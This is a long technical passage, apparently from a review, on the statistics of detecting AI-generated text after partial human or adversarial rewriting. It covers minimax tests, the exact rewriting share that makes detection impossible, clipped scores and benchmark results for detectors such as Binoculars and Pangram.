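### When the assumed budget is slightly wrong

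The limits c′ and c″ depend on ε, so the designer has to assume a value for it. But in the three-word language, the one-sided test gives B and C the same score for any budget from 9.1% to 16.7%, so it just counts As. A test designed for 10% therefore works for every budget in that range. A test designed for 5% fails at 12.8%, which is not much better than the ordinary test.

Vallinayagam and colleagues show that other sources leave much less room for error. Their analysis uses the squared Hellinger distance,

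H² = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²,

summed over all possible words x. The number of independent units needed to separate two known sources is proportional to 1/H², up to constant factors. When either kind of text may be edited, the same rule gives the number needed by the minimax test, with H² measured between the least favourable sources.

Their example uses the two three-symbol sources from the comparison of editing models. The first has probabilities 1/2 − 10s, 1/2 + 8s and 2s, and the second has 1/2, 1/2 and 0, where s is a small number. If the first source is the model and the second is human, only the model produces the third symbol, which could be a rare tool call in an agent's log.

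With a budget of exactly s, a total variation editor can make the third symbol equally frequent in both sources. Only the first two symbols then distinguish the sources, and they contribute about 64s² to H². If the budget is smaller by d, the third symbol has a frequency of s + d in one source and s − d in the other, which adds about d²/s. When s is small, this term can be far larger than 64s² even if d is a small fraction of s.

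With s at one in a million, raising the budget from 0.9s to s multiplies the required length by roughly 160. In general, for any t between 0 and 1/2, raising the budget from s − s^(1+t) to s increases the required length from the order of 1/s^(1+2t) to the order of 1/s². As s shrinks, the rise becomes a negligible fraction of the budget, yet the required length is still multiplied by a power of 1/s. Huber and subtractive editors cause similar jumps at budgets near 2s. The jump also occurs when the third symbol has frequencies of 3s and s, so it does not require a zero in the human source.

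This instability is limited. As long as ε is at most a quarter of the total variation distance (TV) between the clean sources, the required length lies between the order of 1/TV and the order of 1/TV², so a jump can at most square the length, up to a constant factor. Vallinayagam and colleagues also prove that raising ε by less than a small multiple of ε² changes the length by at most a constant factor.

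The large effect in this example also depends on the symbol being very rare. When s is one in a thousand, the same rise from 0.9s to s lengthens the record by less than a fifth. The danger is greatest for a detector that gets most of its evidence from very rare events.

### A test set for too little editing

Underestimating ε can do worse than weaken the test. In the same example, if s is one in a million and the test is designed for a budget of 0.9s, each error rate is about 5% with about 270 million symbols and a threshold of zero on the log score. But if the true budget is s, an editor can put the third symbol into human records slightly more often than the test allows for. Their average score, which should be negative, then becomes slightly positive, and the test wrongly attributes about half of the edited records of this length to the model.

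More data makes this worse, because the average score has the wrong sign. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that one of the two error rates approaches 100% as the record grows, even when the assumed budget falls short of the true one by only a vanishing fraction. In this example, the error is a false accusation under total variation or Huber editing, but a miss under deletions, because the editor entirely removes the symbol from the model's records.

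When human text is known to be unedited, the designer can set the threshold on human text alone. Underestimating ε then reduces the test's power but doesn't raise its false-positive rate. For example, the three-word tests designed for too small a budget keep the false-positive rate the designer set but lose their power against the worst editor.

### How little editing is harmless?

Vallinayagam and colleagues also show that editing increases the required length by at most a constant factor when ε is at most H²/9, where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the clean sources. This holds for all three kinds of editing.

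The proof relies on the fact that changing a share ε of a source moves it by a Hellinger distance of at most √(2ε). Editing both sources as much as the limit allows can therefore remove about 94% of the original distance H, leaving at least 6%. The length of record needed depends on the inverse square of the distance, so as far as this argument alone shows, the "constant factor" could be roughly 300.

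The increase can be much smaller. For the three-word language, H² is about 0.022, so the limit is 0.24% of the words. Even a total variation editor who changes that share of both kinds of text lengthens the required record by only about 11%.

The permitted share of edits, 0.24%, is about one word in 415. At that rate, a text of 160 words, the length at which the ordinary test reaches a 1% false-positive rate and 90% power, would contain less than one edited word on average. The same pattern holds for other sources, because the required length scales as 1/H² and the permitted share of edits scales as H². The result therefore covers occasional corrections in a record of minimum length. Revising every tenth or twentieth word far exceeds the permitted share, unless the sources are very easy to tell apart.

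### Choosing a test without knowing ε

A monitor rarely knows ε, the fraction of a record that someone has rewritten. Fauß and colleagues recommend estimating an unknown quantity when possible and using minimax methods only when it is not. Because ε cannot be estimated from the record, rewriting calls for a minimax test.

If the operator can at least name a maximum amount of rewriting, a test designed for that maximum is the best worst-case choice. The neighbourhood for a larger budget contains the neighbourhoods for all smaller ones, so the guarantee holds for every budget up to the maximum. However, the test needs a longer record. In the three-word language the length doubles if the text is unedited, but with sources like those in the three-symbol example the increase can be polynomial. Fauß and colleagues call the extreme case over-robustification, in which the designer allows for so much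 uncertainty that the test no longer works well under normal conditions.

Rounding ε up is still safer than rounding it down when human records may also contain edits. If ε is too high, the test needs a longer record than necessary, but the operator can work out that length in advance. The test can appear sound on the records used to check it when ε is too low, and then wrongly flag people with growing confidence.

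The alternative is a test that does not use ε at all, such as the one that Chen and colleagues propose. Called the Scheffé test, it counts the words that are more probable under the model than under the human source. In the three-word language, it is the counting test from earlier, with its cut-off at 55% As. If either kind of text may be edited, the sum of the two worst-case error rates is at most

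4 exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2),

for ε below TV/2. To bring this bound down to 10%, the test needs about 740 words with no editing, 2,050 if ε is 2%, and 18,400 if it is 4%. The operator still has to assume something about ε to know how long a record is enough, but a wrong assumption no longer changes the scores.

This test gives every word it counts the same weight, so it ignores the extra evidence in rare but telling events. In the three-symbol example with s at one in a million, the third symbol alone would identify 90% of unedited model records at a length of about 1.2 million symbols. The bound for the Scheffé test requires 74 billion, and a Huber editor with a budget of s raises that to only 115 billion. On records of ordinary length, the test avoids the sudden failure but may never have enough data for a decision. An operator who wants to use the rare events needs a credible upper limit on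 the rewriting from outside the record, for example from who had access to the log and for how long.

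## How much rewriting makes unwatermarked model text undetectable at any length?

Clipping limits how much each edited word can weaken a test, but no test works once edited model text has the same distribution as human text. Li and colleagues proved in September 2026 exactly how much rewriting makes the distributions match when each word depends on earlier ones and people write in many different styles. Every detector fails at or above that amount, however long the text, but with any less rewriting there is a test whose errors shrink to zero as the text grows.

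### Writers, model and editor

Li and colleagues treat text as a finite-order Markov process, so the probabilities of the next token depend only on the previous K tokens, where K can be any fixed number. Those K tokens are the context, s, and the model produces token x in context s with probability p₁(x | s).

Human writing is a class of sources, one for each possible writer or style, and each source s has its own probabilities p₀(x | s). The detector must keep its false-positive rate low for every source, not just on average. The model is a single source with known probabilities, and only its text is edited.

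The edits follow Huber's model at each position, and the replacement source may depend on everything written so far.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that in every context, the model and all the human writers can produce the same set of tokens, so no single token proves who wrote the text. The second is that text can move from any context to any other without being locked into a fixed cycle, so every context keeps recurring in a long text. Li and colleagues illustrate this with conversations about science, art or everyday decisions, which can turn to philosophy and back.

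### The largest ratio sets the boundary

The boundary depends on the quantity

D₀ = min over writers of [ max over s and x of ln( p₁(x | s) / p₀(x | s) ) ].

For each writer, find the token and context where the model's probability exceeds the writer's by the largest factor. Then take the writer for whom this largest factor is smallest. If that factor is R, then D₀ = ln R, and detection is impossible exactly when

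ε ≥ 1 − exp(−D₀) = 1 − 1/R.

"Impossible" here means that the worst-case false-positive rate and the worst-case miss rate add up to at least 1 for every detector and every text length. If a detector flags at most 5% of any writer's texts, some editor can keep it from catching more than 5% of the edited model texts, which is no better than flagging texts at random.

The three-word language has one writer and does not depend on context. Its largest ratio is 1.2, for A, so D₀ is about 0.182 and the boundary is 1 − 1/1.2, or one sixth.

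C does not enter this calculation, even though a C is the strongest evidence that a single word of unedited text can give. The editor can easily add the Cs that the model underuses, but can reduce the surplus of As only by overwriting all words at the same rate. The boundary therefore depends on how much the model overuses a word. If the two sources swapped roles, the largest ratio would be 2 and the boundary would be 50%.

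### Imitation above the boundary

The impossibility half of the proof constructs an editor who imitates one human writer perfectly. In any context, a share 1 − ε of the model's probability for each token survives. The editor can therefore produce a source q only if

q(x) ≥ (1 − ε)p₁(x) for every token x.

This condition is also sufficient. The replacement source has to supply whatever is missing, so its probabilities are

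b(x) = [q(x) − (1 − ε)p₁(x)] / ε.

None of these is negative, and they sum to [1 − (1 − ε)]/ε = 1, so b is a valid source.

Now let q be a human writer's probabilities, p₀. The condition becomes that the largest ratio p₁(x | s)/p₀(x | s), over every token and context, is at most 1/(1 − ε). If it holds, the edited text has exactly the same distribution as that writer's text, whatever its length. The editor needs only one such writer and will pick the easiest, so D₀ takes a minimum over writers.

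In the three-word language with ε = 1/6, the surviving words contribute frequencies of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.083. Human text has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the shortfalls are 0, 0.05 and 0.117. Dividing these by 1/6 gives replacement probabilities of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and the edited text then matches the human frequencies exactly. With ε = 10%, the surviving As alone make up 54% of the text, so no choice of replacements can match the 50% in human text.

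### A collection of clipped tests below the boundary

The other half of the proof builds a test that works. Take one writer and one context. Of all the sources that the editor can produce, the closest to this writer in KL divergence is

q*(x) = max{(1 − ε)p₁(x), c p₀(x)},

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The test gives token x Huber's clipped score, ln(q*(x)/p₀(x)).

Below the boundary, the editor cannot match any writer in every context, so for each writer, q* differs from p₀ in at least one context. In any such context, the writer's own text has an average score of minus the KL divergence, which is negative. Every context keeps recurring, so the writer's average score over a long text settles at a negative value, −d.

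Edited model text rarely scores that low. Let r(x) = p₀(x)/q*(x). This ratio takes its highest value, 1/c, on the tokens to which q* adds probability, so no other choice of replacements can give r a higher average than q* does. Under q*, that average is the sum of p₀(x), which is 1. Each new token of edited text therefore multiplies the running product of these ratios by a factor that averages at most 1, whatever came before. The product over n tokens also averages at most 1, so it reaches exp(nt) with probability at most exp(−nt). The product reaches exp(nt) exactly when the average score is −t or lower. If 0 < t < d, long texts by this writer nearly always score below −t, while the probability that edited model texts do so shrinks exponentially with length.

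With 10% rewriting in the three-word language, r is 0.926 for A and 1.087 for B and C. The average r is 1 under the worst replacements and 0.984 if the editor adds only As.

A class may contain infinitely many writers, but a score designed for one writer also works for others who write similarly. Li and colleagues assume that the class is compact, which lets them cover it with a finite number N of representative writers. The test attributes a text to a human if its average score for at least one representative is −t or lower. The test then misses edited model text with probability at most N exp(−nt), and the false-positive rate for every writer goes to zero.

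### When human text may contain edits too

The theorem's protection applies only to people whose writing nobody has altered. If a share ε of human text may also come from an arbitrary source, the class of human writers expands to include every edited version of their work, which lowers the boundary.

Its new position follows from the same inequality. Suppose that edited human text and edited model text share a source q. Then q(x) must be at least (1 − ε)p₀(x) and at least (1 − ε)p₁(x), so it must be at least 1 − ε times the larger of the two. Summed over all words, the larger of the two probabilities comes to 1 + TV. A common source therefore exists exactly when (1 − ε)(1 + TV) ≤ 1, or

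TV ≤ ε/(1 − ε), which is the same as ε ≥ TV/(1 + TV).

Chen, Gao and Ren construct the two replacement sources explicitly in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) to show that some estimation errors are unavoidable. Each editor adds only words that the other editor's original source uses more, in proportion to the difference.

In the three-word language, TV is 0.1 and the boundary is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. If As replace one human word in eleven and Cs replace one model word in eleven, both texts have probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Rewriting 10% of the words can therefore defeat the detector when both kinds of text contain edits, but not when only model text does, because the boundary is then 16.7%. The operator needs to know how people produced the records to decide which case applies, because it can't be determined from the words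 alone.

Published guarantees often hold only up to a limit below 9.1%. Saha and Ramdas keep the 5% limit for total variation editing even when the editor overwrites blindly, and Chen and colleagues need the same limit for their error bound on the Scheffé test. In this language, the Scheffé test works up to 8.3%, where the share of As in edited model text can fall to the test's cut-off of 55%. Moving the cut-off to 54.5% makes the test work for every budget below 9.1%, and using it still doesn't require knowing ε.

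### One rare word can move the boundary

D₀ depends only on the largest ratio of the model's probability for a word to people's, even if that word is rare. Suppose the three-word language gains a word E, which the model uses once in a million words and people use once in a billion. The other probabilities barely change, but the largest ratio is now 1,000, so D₀ rises from 16.7% to 99.9%.

At ordinary lengths, this makes almost no difference. An editor who overwrites 20% of the words can give A, B and C their human proportions, which leaves only E as evidence. In a 1,000-word text, the best possible detector's power then exceeds its false-positive rate by at most 0.08 percentage points. For the detector to catch 90% of texts edited this way, each text would have to be about 2.9 million words long.

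Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, use two measures that help explain the difference. For each word, they calculated the ratio and the gap between the share of biomedical abstracts containing it in 2024 and the share expected from earlier trends. "Delves" had a ratio of 28, while the far more common "potential" had a gap of 5.2 percentage points. They note that the ratio highlights rare words and the gap highlights common ones. For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.009, whereas a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 0.1.

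The one-sided boundary depends on the largest ratio, while the two-sided boundary depends on the total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between probabilities. The table applies both formulas to these figures, treating them as word probabilities. It also includes a two-word example from Li and colleagues, in which the words have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 in human text and 0.8 and 0.2 in model text.

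| Sources | Largest ratio | TV | Boundary, edits to model text only | Boundary, edits to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word language | 1.2 | 0.1 | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Two-word example | 2 | 0.4 | 50% | 28.6% |
| One word rises from 0.001 to 0.01 | 10 | 0.009 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Three-word language with E | 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 9.1% |

Real models overuse some words enormously. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,000 pieces of creative writing from gemma-3-12b, a small open-weight model, and found that the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human text. Taken at face value, that ratio puts the boundary above 99.99%. But part of the ratio reflects genre, because the human figures for single words came from a general word-frequency list and invented names are more common in fiction. It also compares overall frequencies, whereas D₀ compares probabilities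 within a context. Still, the phrase "heart hammered ribs" (with the small words removed) was 1,192 times as common in the model's writing as in a human collection made up largely of creative writing and older books.

The boundary is also this high only because the editor overwrites words blindly. An editor who can choose which words to change can remove every E with very few edits, and then needs to alter only about 10% of the words in the three-word language, with or without E. Someone revising a story can notice an odd name, so the one-sided boundary may greatly overstate how much revision is needed to defeat a detector.

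The definition of ε has a similar effect, because it limits the probability of replacement at each position separately. Suppose that the largest ratio is 100 in a context that covers 1% of positions, and 1.2 elsewhere. The theorem puts the boundary at 99%. But an editor who overwrites 99% of the words in the rare context and a sixth of the words elsewhere also reproduces human text exactly, and overwrites only 17.5% of all words. The theorem excludes this editor at any ε below 99%. Most people would understand the question to be about the share of the whole document that is rewritten, and a limit of 17.5% on that share would allow this editor.

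### A broader class of writers lowers the boundary

Adding writers to the human class can lower D₀ but never raise it. Suppose a second writer in the three-word language uses A, B and C with probabilities 0.56, 0.3 and 0.14. The largest ratio of the model's probability for a word to this writer's is 0.6/0.56, or 1.07, so D₀ falls from 16.7% to 6.7%. If some writer's probabilities matched the model's exactly, D₀ would be zero and detection would be impossible even without editing.

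This result depends on requiring the detector to avoid falsely accusing any writer. With 10% rewriting, an editor can make the model's text match the second writer's. A detector that flags texts with more than 53% As would still catch the edited text and would rarely accuse the first writer, but it would flag nearly all of the second writer's long texts. No statistical method can avoid this tradeoff, so someone has to decide whether those false accusations are acceptable.

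Knowing more about the suspected author helps the detector. If a teacher has enough of one student's earlier work to estimate that student's probabilities, the class of possible authors shrinks to one writer, and the boundary cannot fall. The editor must also match a single writer in every context. One writer who resembles the model in news reports and another who resembles it in fiction lower the boundary less than one writer who resembles it in both.

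The human class also has to include writing that people have polished in ordinary ways. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared human manuscripts with professionally edited versions and found that editing can change the output of AI detectors. The study included no model-generated text, so it cannot show how much closer editing brings a manuscript to a model's style. It does show that a human class built only from unedited drafts would leave out some of the writers a detector judges.

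People can also pick up a model's favourite words, and Kobak and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish these people's writing from text a model produced. They expect this borrowing to have a much smaller and slower effect, but where it happens, it reduces the ratios for the words that keep the boundary high.

### How far the theorem applies to real text

The impossibility result needs weaker assumptions than the possibility result. Imitation requires only one writer whose probabilities are never too far below the model's, so it does not depend on shared vocabularies or recurring contexts. If people use a word that the model never produces, the editor can add it. If only the model produces a word, the ratio of the model's probability to the writer's is infinite, so no rewriting budget below 100% allows exact imitation, but the word may still be too rare to help a detector.

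The test for use below the boundary needs the further assumption that text has a finite order, but English seems to have very long-range dependencies. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well language models predict the next character of web pages as they receive more of the preceding text. Predictions kept improving up to about 10,000 characters. In a finite-order process, they would stop improving once the context was longer than the order. Predictions for poetry seemed to level off earlier. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) also describes evidence that distant parts of a text share information.

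The theorem allows any finite K, so these findings do not contradict it. But 10,000 characters is about 2,000 tokens, and one of the models that Scheibner and colleagues used has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so the number of possible contexts of that length has about 10,000 digits. The proof relies on contexts recurring often enough for averages to converge, and no real document comes close to containing them all.

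The proof guarantees little at a given length, even for a tiny language. It bounds the distance between the distribution of the current context and its long-run distribution. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, an order of 2 and a smallest token probability of one in a million, this bound is multiplied by about 1 − 10⁻⁶ every two tokens, so it takes about 2 million tokens to fall to 37% of its starting value. Actual texts may approach the long-run distribution far sooner, but the theorem does not establish that.

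The bound on the miss rate, N exp(−nt), holds at every length, but nobody knows N or t for real writing. A more varied class needs more representatives, which increases N. At the same t, going from one representative to 1,000 means the text must be about four times as long for the bound to fall to 10%. As ε approaches the boundary, t can shrink towards zero, so the required length can grow without limit.

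Building the test also requires knowing ε, the probabilities of every human writer in the class, and the model's probabilities under the prompt and settings that produced the text. The prompt matters because an instruction to write in a certain style can change the model's probabilities throughout a document. The model matters too, since Paech and colleagues found that different model families overuse different words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human class and ε are generally unknown in practice. They apply the test's lower limit on token scores to existing detectors instead of building the test itself.

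## How do working detectors hold up under partial replacement, and does clipping help?

Existing detectors are practical because they only compare the text with the predictions of a scoring model. But most of them, like the ordinary likelihood-ratio test, don't limit how much a single token can contribute to the score.

### What each detector measures

Log likelihood, rank and log rank all rely on models' tendency to write probable tokens. Model text therefore usually has a higher likelihood than human text, and its tokens are nearer the top of the scoring model's list of candidates.

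One unlikely word changes a text's average rank far more than its average log probability or average log rank. Suppose a 200-token text has an average rank of 10, an average log probability of −2 and an average log rank of 1. An editor replaces one token with a word at rank 5,000 that has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The average rank rises from 10 to about 35, while the average log probability falls only to −2.05 and the average log rank rises only to 1.04.

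None of these scores accounts for how predictable the next word was. The name of a village, for example, is hard to guess whether a person or a model writes it. The entropy gap corrects for this by subtracting the model's uncertainty at each position from the surprise of the token that occurred. If the scoring model generated the text by sampling from its own probabilities, the two are equal on average and the gap is close to zero. In human text, the surprise is typically greater than the uncertainty, so the gap is positive.

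Binoculars makes a similar correction by dividing by a cross-entropy. This is the average surprisal of each token under the model used in the numerator, if the other model had chosen the token. The log-likelihood–log-rank ratio is usually higher for model text. Li and colleagues had to learn from data whether high entropy pointed to a model or a human, and the answer varied between collections of texts.

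The correction matters even when the text is unedited. At a target false-positive rate of 5%, log likelihood caught all of the unedited model-written stories but between 3% and 7% of the encyclopaedia passages, depending on the generator. The entropy gap caught 87%, 97% and 47% of the encyclopaedia passages from the three generators.

### Two thresholds for a score that averages over tokens

Li and colleagues prove a theorem about clipping that applies to any score that averages over tokens and is higher for machine-like text. A ratio also fits this form once the detector's threshold t is fixed, because the ratio exceeds t exactly when the average of (numerator − t × denominator) is above zero.

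Let μ₁ be the average score of unedited model text, μ₀ the highest long-run average of any human writer, and m the lowest score that a token can have. The most damaging editor replaces a share ε of the tokens with the lowest-scoring one, which brings the average down to (1 − ε)μ₁ + εm. That is below μ₀ when ε exceeds

ε₋ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ − m).

Above ε₋, the unclipped test loses its worst-case power, because a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any human writer also misses nearly all edited texts as they get longer.

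Now raise every token score below m + r to that floor, and let h be the largest long-run share of any writer's tokens that this affects. Edited model text now averages at least (1 − ε)μ₁ + ε(m + r), and human text at most μ₀ + hr. The clipped test therefore succeeds on long texts if ε is below

ε₊ = (μ₁ − μ₀ − hr) / (μ₁ − m − r),

or below 1 if the formula gives a larger number. When ε₋ is smaller than ε₊, clipping makes the difference between success and complete failure for every ε between them.

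The floor adds at least εr to the average of the edited text and at most hr to the human average. Clipping therefore widens the guaranteed gap when ε, the share of tokens the editor replaces, is larger than h, the share of human tokens the floor affects.

For example, in the three-word language with the extra word D, whose log likelihood ratio is −6.9, the formula gives an ε₋ of 1.4%, or about three Ds in a 200-word text. Clipping scores at a floor of −0.69, the score of C, changes only D's score. With this floor, h is 0.1% and ε₊ is 12%.

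Without D, the theorem does not guarantee that clipping helps. C is then the lowest-scoring word and makes up 20% of human text, so h is larger than ε₋, which is 11.9%. But the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a clipped test still works in that language for any rewriting below 16.7%. The theorem does not cover this case because it accounts for how much clipping raises the scores of replacement words but not how much it raises the scores of the model's own Cs.

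These formulas apply to a score that behaves the same way in every context. If the model's average score or the lowest available score varies between contexts, ε₋ rises and ε₊ falls. Li and colleagues simulated sources with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a memory of 10 or 100 tokens to test whether a gap can still remain between the two thresholds. They found a gap in 40 of 48 combinations of source and score. All eight failures came from sources in which people used rare tokens 45% of the time, so clipping removed too much evidence of human writing. In one successful setting with 4,096 tokens and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the clipped tests caught at least 99.85% of the edited sequences, but the unclipped tests caught none.

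### Human passages inside model text

In their controlled study, Li and colleagues edited the same model continuations that they had used to measure power on unedited text. They paired each of three generators (Granite 8B, Mistral 24B and Qwen 32B) with each of three collections (encyclopaedia passages, news articles and stories). Each of the nine pairs had 3,000 human texts: 500 to choose the clipping level, 500 to set the threshold and 2,000 for the test. They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of each continuation with passages from the human version, either at random places or at the end. The replacements at the end used the human passages to which the generator assigned the lowest probability.

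The clipping levels came from the token scores of unedited text. On news articles with Granite, for example, the rank detector counted every rank beyond 7 as 7, and log likelihood counted every probability below 0.2% as 0.2%. For Binoculars, the cap applied only to the surprise in the numerator. The table gives power at a target false-positive rate of 5%, averaged over the nine pairs.

| Detector | Unedited | Unedited, clipped | 20% replaced at random | Same, clipped | 20% replaced at the end | Same, clipped |
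|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood | 62.6% | 59.7% | 9.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% | 28.7% |
| Rank | 70.7% | 65.4% | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.3% | 34.3% |
| Log rank | 67.0% | 63.9% | 12.1% | 21.6% | 24.8% | 33.9% |
| Log-likelihood–log-rank ratio | 71.2% | 67.7% | 22.3% | 48.5% | 30.0% | 51.4% |
| Entropy | 23.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% | 22.7% | 18.4% | 20.4% |
| Entropy gap | 91.6% | 87.5% | 61.5% | 84.6% | 71.3% | 82.8% |
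| Binoculars | 92.0% | 92.5% | 58.8% | 85.7% | 65.3% | 81.0% |

Clipping helps every detector at 20% replacement, but by very different amounts. Binoculars loses 33.2 points to random replacement and recovers 26.9 with clipping, while log likelihood loses 53.4 and recovers only 7.6. Entropy barely changes because it doesn't depend on which token occurred, so replacement affects it only through the context.

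The rank detector's fall to 0.1% is worse than chance, since flagging 5% of texts at random would catch about 5% of the model's. Its AUROC under random replacement, averaged over all six replacement rates, was 0.068, which means it nearly always scored partly replaced model text as more human than real human text. The cause is probably the joins between unrelated passages, where Li and colleagues did not repair the grammar. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.932 on these texts, so the information needed to detect them was still present, but the reversed detector would fail on unedited ones. An editor who smoothed the joins would leave less of that information, so we can infer little about careful revision from this result.

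On unedited text, clipping lowers the power of five of the seven detectors. The exceptions are entropy and Binoculars, and the average gain for Binoculars comes from a single pair, encyclopaedia passages with Qwen. For that pair, clipping raised power from 55.1% to 64.7%, but it also raised the false-positive rate on the test texts from 2.9% to 6.7%. Across the other eight pairs, clipping lowered Binoculars' power by about 0.6 points on average.

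Clipping can reduce power on unedited text much more at stricter thresholds. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, it cut the rank detector's power on unedited Granite-generated news articles from 99.6% to 51.3%. For Binoculars, clipping lowered average power over false-positive rates of 0 to 5% from 90.2% to 87.3% on unedited text, but raised it from 39.9% to 67.5% under random replacement. A school that allows very few false accusations should therefore expect less than the 85.7% in the table.

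The texts used to choose the clipping levels contained the same two kinds of replacement as the test texts, so the gains show what clipping achieves when the designer knows roughly what kind of editing to expect.

### Smaller gains on a benchmark of many edits

RAID, the benchmark of altered texts, covers eight kinds of writing and eleven kinds of edit, from British spellings to full paraphrases. Li and colleagues tested all eleven altered versions of 5,149 model texts and chose a separate clipping level for each kind of edit. The table shows power before and after clipping for four of the detectors, again at a target of 5%.

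| Edit | Rank | Log-likelihood–log-rank ratio | Entropy gap | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed capital letters | 22.0% → 53.4% | 59.2% → 62.7% | 65.4% → 68.9% | 74.1% → 74.5% |
| British spelling | 39.5% → 63.3% | 65.0% → 69.9% | 72.5% → 73.4% | 78.7% → 79.0% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% → 35.7% | 38.8% → 48.1% | 75.8% → 75.8% | 80.8% → 80.8% |
| Synonyms | 12.0% → 15.6% | 20.0% → 24.4% | 28.1% → 32.2% | 43.6% → 49.9% |

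Rank gains the most from clipping, but much of the gain is unrelated to editing. Clipping also raised Rank's power on RAID's unedited texts, from 47.9% to about 65% for most of the chosen levels, because a few tokens with enormous ranks make the plain average a bad score for any text.

For Binoculars, the gains from clipping are mostly below one point. The exception is synonym edits, where the gain is larger, but the clipping level that helped on edited text reduced power on unedited text from 80.0% to 70.7% and raised the false-positive rate from 4.6% to 5.6%. For log likelihood, the tuning procedure selected no clipping for eight of the eleven kinds of edit.

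A plausible reason is that clipping only changes extreme token scores, and many of these edits produce few of them. A paraphrasing program writes fluent sentences made of probable words, so it shifts the average through small score changes at many positions, which clipping does not remove.

An operator also rarely knows which kind of edit to expect. When Li and colleagues used one clipping level for all eleven kinds of edit, the rank detector still improved by about 20 points, while Binoculars rose from 72.2% to 72.3%.

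RAID cannot show how detection power falls as editing increases, because the main kinds of edit vary with the share of tokens changed. Binoculars caught 74.3% of texts with up to 5% of their tokens changed, 82.8% of those with 5% to 10% changed, and 60.9% of those with 10% to 20% changed.

These edits fall outside the theory. They alter a finished text, whereas the theorem assumes that the model continues from each altered word. Some also insert or delete words, which the theorem does not allow. RAID's generators differ from the scoring model, so the scores don't use the source's true probabilities. The theorem also concerns the worst possible editor and very long texts, but a spelling converter's changes aren't optimized to evade a detector, and the detectors process at most 512 tokens. The controlled study also made its replacements in finished text, so some of these objections apply to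 it too.

### Trained classifiers and mixed text

A trained classifier learns the difference between human and model writing from labelled examples, so it can use patterns that these formulas do not capture. Recent studies mostly test such classifiers on human drafts that an AI model has polished. A lightly polished draft counts here as a model text with ε close to 1, because nearly every word is still the person's.

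*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had AI models lightly refine published abstracts. For abstracts from 2013 to 2015, the commercial classifier Pangram flagged 64% of the refined versions and GPTZero, another commercial classifier, flagged 38%. Neither flagged any of the originals. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% of the refined versions and 14.9% of the originals, while GPTZero flagged 49% and 8.9%. Some of these later originals may already contain AI text.

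The study counts these flags as errors because many guidelines permit light editing. For someone who wants to find any AI involvement, the flags are correct detections, and 64% is the detector's true positive rate.

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) encountered the same ambiguity in *SnapJudge*. They trained classifiers on mathematical proofs and prose from scientific papers. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.005%, the classifiers flagged about 17% to 42% of peer reviews that people had written and an AI model had polished. They then trained a version with a third category for polished text and tested it on human passages that a model had rewritten in full for fluency and clarity. At the same false-positive rate, the three-category classifier that reads plain text recognised 65.5% of the polished prose as not purely human, but only 32.6% of the polished proofs.

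Commercial classifiers have a similar third label, "mixed", but using it to catch partly AI-written text produces more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram both have very low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counts as a detection. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and its less confident verdicts also counted, and Pangram's rose considerably when "mixed" also counted.

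Other classifiers estimate how much AI editing a text contains. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) predicts for each word whether an AI model edited it and how heavily, then averages the results. On human texts, the average score rose from 0.040 when a model was asked to polish the smallest share of the text to 0.183 when it was asked to polish the largest. The rank correlation between share and score was only 0.507, so a single text's score is a rough guide to how much of it the model changed. Light edits to many words and heavy edits to a few can also give the same score. These results measure how well the score ranks texts and can't be converted into power at a fixed false-positive rate.

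### A poor test or a true limit?

If a second test catches more of the same texts at the same false-positive rate, the first test failed to use information in them. By this standard, most of the failures above are due to the test. Clipping alone recovers about four-fifths of what Binoculars lost to random replacement. Log likelihood catches only 16.8% of the texts even after clipping, while clipped Binoculars catches 85.7% of the same texts, so the remaining problem is the log likelihood score itself. On RAID texts with look-alike characters in place of ordinary letters, log likelihood does better, catching 91.4% compared with 37.6% for Binoculars.

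Trained classifiers fail in the same way. Huang and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on proofs written entirely by leading AI models, using plain text extracted from a PDF. It caught 32.4% with its own labels and 65.6% after they reset its threshold to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A text classifier they trained on proofs caught 87.7% at that rate, and one that reads an image of the page caught 91.8%. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), the classifier EditLens separated AI-edited from AI-generated text with at most 77.6% accuracy, while a logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 93.2%. EditLens was better at separating human from AI-edited text, with 93.1% accuracy compared with 69.8% for the regression.

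The exact boundary for undetectability is also unlikely to explain the losses in the controlled study. Ordinary human passages only dilute the model's text, so in theory a long enough text would still be detectable at any replacement rate below 100%. But these texts had about 220 tokens, and at that length even the best possible test misses some. Nobody knows how many of the 14.3% that clipped Binoculars missed would also be missed by the best possible test.

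Synonym replacement is a better candidate for a true limit on detection. None of the seven detectors caught more than half of the texts altered this way, with or without clipping. Replacing a model's favoured words can remove the excess that identifies its text, which is closer to imitation than to dilution. The result doesn't prove a limit, because a classifier trained on such texts might do better.

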